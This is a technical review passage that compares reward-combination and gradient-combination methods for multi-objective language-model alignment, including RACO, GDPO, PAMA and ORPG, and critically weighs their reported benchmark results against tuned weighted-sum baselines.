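*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* reports clearer gains for RACO, a clipped version of CAGrad that trains on preference pairs. The baselines were DPO Loss Weight, which trains on a weighted sum of the same losses, and AMoPO, which balances objectives according to the model's confidence in its outputs. All three methods used five weight settings, from 0.2 to 0.8.

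The first task was to train Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B to write summaries that are both good and short. On 2,000 held-out pairs, RACO had the best Pareto front for both models. When the weights were unequal, the baselines generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. These results are based on the probabilities that the models assigned to existing summaries, so they don't show what the models would write. In a second test, judge models scored newly written summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts for quality and faithfulness to the source, and RACO again had the better front.

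RACO had an extra setting, the correction radius c. The experiments used 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama chat models, 0.7 for the Gemma chat model, and 0.8 for the versions without instruction tuning. DPO Loss Weight is RACO with c = 0, so RACO can look better than this baseline partly because the best c was selected from several values. However, results on Qwen changed little between c = 0.35 and c = 0.45. In theory, both methods approach stationary points of the same weighted loss, so a gap between their fronts suggests that training ended before they converged or that they approached different stationary points.

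The safety task used BeaverTails, a benchmark with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with each baseline's. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. They stayed above 50% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B-Base, but some fell below 50% on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct when the helpfulness weight was 0.2 or 0.5. The paper attributes these lower rates to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which this judge did not reward.

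The reported win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that the evaluation used 83 prompts and counted a tie as half a win. With that many prompts, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, and only about a third of the rates differ from 50% by more than two standard errors. The evidence is therefore weaker for safety than for summaries.

The summary experiments also tested the clipping rule on its own. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the less important objective. Clipping improved the held-out results for both objectives, and the effect was largest at the most uneven weights.

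### Combining advantages instead of gradients

Some alternatives to MGDA combine the rewards before computing gradients. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total within each group of responses. GDPO, which Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced in *GDPO* (2026), normalises each reward separately and then adds the resulting advantages.

Normalising rewards after adding them together can erase useful differences. Suppose two tests each give a reward of 0 or 1, and each group has two responses, one of which passes neither test. The other response passes one test in the first group and both tests in the second. The totals are 1 and 0 in the first group and 2 and 0 in the second, but GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both. Normalising each reward separately before adding gives advantages of +1 and −1 in the first group and +2 and −2 in the second, so the response that passed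 both tests gets twice as much reinforcement.

Before clipping takes effect, GDPO's gradient for one prompt is Σ ĝ_i/std_i, where std_i is the standard deviation of reward i within the group. The weights 1/std_i don't depend on the angles between the gradients, so a step can still lower one of the rewards.

In the earlier example of four responses to a partly dangerous request, the standard deviations are 1.58 for helpfulness and 1.73 for harmlessness, and the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 2). GDPO's update vector is therefore about (−0.52, 1.15), which raises the helpfulness loss by 0.52η and lowers the harmlessness loss by 3.35η. GD²PO, a later method, is designed to prevent such trade-offs by filtering out conflicting advantages and reweighting each group.

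Fang and colleagues compared all three methods by training Qwen3-4B on helpfulness and harmlessness, with three runs per method. Average helpfulness was 5.107 for GRPO, 5.174 for GDPO and 5.168 for GD²PO. Average harmlessness was 6.411, 6.435 and 6.458 respectively. The standard deviation across runs was as high as 0.047 for harmlessness, so normalising the rewards separately made at most a small difference. The two rewards come from similar reward models, so GRPO's loss of information may matter little here. The argument for GDPO is stronger when the rewards are pass-or-fail tests, as in the example with two responses.

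PAMA also works with advantages, but reinforces a response only if it scores above the baseline on every reward. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* compares it with a fixed weighted sum and with a method called MGDA-UB. MGDA-UB computes its weights from the advantages alone, so its results are weak evidence about plain MGDA. GPT-2 learned to write long, positive film reviews, and LLaMA-2 7B learned to give long, harmless answers.

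| Model and reward | Runs | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive sentiment | 8 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2, harmlessness | 1 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2, length | 1 | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

PAMA scored highest on both rewards with GPT-2. With LLaMA-2, PAMA scored highest on harmlessness but by far the lowest on length, and none of the three methods beat another on both rewards there. The paper nevertheless concludes that PAMA optimises both rewards effectively. The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, so PAMA's answers with LLaMA-2 averaged about 440 characters, compared with 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA-UB. Shorter answers may be easier to keep harmless.

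A single run on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, used rewards for humor and length. PAMA improved both, the weighted sum mainly improved length, and MGDA-UB made both worse.

PAMA differs from the baselines both in how it combines rewards and in discarding negative advantages. Training with a weighted sum of the rewards while also discarding negative advantages would show how much of the gain comes from PAMA's rule for combining rewards.

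### When the gradients mostly agree

ORPG computes a full gradient for each reward, as MGDA does. Fang and colleagues compared it with GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO by training the same Qwen3-4B model for the same number of steps with each method. They also switched off ORPG's two parts in turn: coordination, which rebalances compatible gradients, and the conflict rule. The table gives average scores on three sets of prompts, over three training runs.

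| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Aligned-MTL | 5.065 | 6.501 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Plain sum of the gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Conflict rule only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Coordination only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Coordination accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to the plain sum raised helpfulness by 0.37 and harmlessness by 0.16. Adding the conflict rule as well raised them by another 0.03 and 0.05. Neither CAGrad nor Aligned-MTL, which transforms the gradients to make them perpendicular and equally long, beat the plain sum.

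The gradients never conflicted in either the plain-sum run or the run with only the conflict rule. The rule therefore never changed an update, so the two runs used the same algorithm in practice. The differences between them, 0.019 for helpfulness and 0.015 for harmlessness, must be due to chance.

Conflicts appeared only in the two versions with coordination, and only late in training. By then, these versions had also reached higher rewards. Over the last 20 steps, full ORPG averaged 1.52 for helpfulness and 2.01 for harmlessness on the training scale, compared with 1.16 and 1.46 for GDPO. Conflicts may arise only after the policy has made the improvements that raise both rewards. If so, resolving conflicts would matter more in longer runs than in these, which lasted 100 steps.

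ORPG's advantage also varied with the prompts. On Alpaca, the set of general instructions used for training, it beat the best of GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO by 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, whose prompts focus on safety, its leads were only 0.14 and 0.03. So the method helped least on the prompts where the two goals seem most likely to clash. The scores come from the reward models used in training, so an independent judge might rank the methods differently.

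When the two gradients agree, ORPG's update is a sum of them with positive weights, so at any single step a suitably weighted sum would move the model in the same direction. In the earlier example, with gradients of (1, 0) for helpfulness and (2.4, 3.2) for harmlessness, ORPG in effect gives helpfulness about 1.6 times the weight of harmlessness. The only weighted sum in Fang and colleagues' comparison of gradient rules uses equal weights. A fixed sum with more weight on the shorter gradient might achieve much of the same gain.

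The comparison also leaves out plain MGDA, which changes the balance between rewards even when gradients agree. For the same pair, MGDA puts all the weight on helpfulness because the helpfulness gradient is much shorter. Per unit of distance, the helpfulness loss then falls by 1 instead of 0.73 with the plain sum, and the harmlessness loss falls by 2.4 instead of 3.9. MGDA therefore corrects the balance much more strongly than ORPG does, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would help or overcorrect.

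Resolving conflicts mattered more in mathematics, where the model was rewarded for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Removing conflict resolution from ORPG lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Averaged over five benchmarks, full ORPG solved 66.7% of problems with 2,554 tokens per answer, while the starting model solved about 65.6% with 3,165. The three baselines solved 59% to 61%. GRPO used 1,568 tokens per answer and GDPO used 1,392.

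The baselines thus traded accuracy for brevity, which Fang and colleagues did not want. ORPG prioritized correctness, and the baselines might also have stayed more accurate with a lower weight on length. The gap is smaller in hypervolume, which accounts for both accuracy and brevity. ORPG scored 0.523, GD²PO 0.513 and the starting model 0.493.

Conflict is much more likely in the summary data of *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, where quality and conciseness disagree on 60% of pairs. How this affects the gradients at the start of training follows from the loss. For each pair, let u be the gradient of β times the log-probability of the better summary minus that of the worse one. Let a be the sum of u over the pairs where the objectives disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, and let b be the same quantity for the pairs where they agree. At the first step, each pair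 contributes with a factor of one half, so the gradients of the quality and conciseness losses are

g_1 = −½(b + a)

g_2 = −½(b − a)

and their inner product is

g_1·g_2 = ¼(‖b‖² − ‖a‖²)

The gradients conflict if a is longer than b. With 60% disagreement, if the average u is about equally long in both groups, a is about 1.5 times as long as b and the gradients conflict. RACO's strong results on summaries are therefore compatible with the lack of conflict in ORPG's early training. How often gradients conflict depends on the rewards, the prompts and how far training has progressed, so a rate measured in one experiment may not apply to another.

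### Would tuned weights do as well?

The main objection to gradient methods comes from supervised multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks from labelled examples. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses matched or beat specialised methods, including MGDA, if training also used standard regularisation. The paper suggests that many of these methods work partly by regularising the network. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared whole trade-off curves on language and vision tasks and found that the specialised methods achieved no better trade-offs than weighted sums of the losses.

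Kurin, Xin and their colleagues measured what tuned weighted sums achieve on common benchmarks. Hu and colleagues replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), but addressed a different question. They proved that, for simple linear networks, some solutions can't be reached with any weights. Li and colleagues cite the paper's argument that weighted sums can miss balanced trade-offs as a reason to use MGDA. The proof may matter less for language models, which can mix different behaviors by sampling.

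The language-model experiments can't settle the dispute, because most of them tried only one setting of the weights.

| Study | Plain MGDA tested? | Weighted-sum baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Yes | Equal weights |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, with last-layer gradients | Four settings, compared with P-GAPO |
| *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* | No, only an approximation | One fixed setting |
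| Vári-Kakas and colleagues | No | Equal weights |
| *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* | No | Five settings |
| Fang and colleagues | No | Equal weights |

The two studies that varied the weights had different results. P-GAPO beat the weighted sum at only some weight settings, whereas RACO had the better Pareto front on both summarization tasks. Neither study compared plain MGDA with a tuned weighted sum.

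Equal weights are also an arbitrary choice when the rewards have different scales. A gradient method that rescales the rewards may then outperform equal weighting only because it corrects for those scales, which a developer could do once before training.

The studies generally give each method the same number of training steps or passes through the data, not the same amount of computation. This favors methods that use separate gradients, which need more computation per step. A rough estimate from ORPG's timings suggests that separate gradients made its mathematics run take about 50% longer. If so, a weighted sum could have trained for about 150 steps in the same time instead of 100. The extra steps might have mattered, because Fang and colleagues' reward curves were still separating between steps 60 and 80.

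Tuning also takes compute. Trying five settings of the weights takes five runs, which use more than three times as much compute as one run that is 50% longer. A method that found a good balance in a single run would therefore be useful even if a tuned sum could match it. But the gradient methods need some tuning too. Li and colleagues tried two values of p, RACO's developers chose c separately for different models, and Fang and colleagues tested five configurations of ORPG for each task. All five configurations beat GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO, so ORPG at least doesn't appear to need careful tuning.
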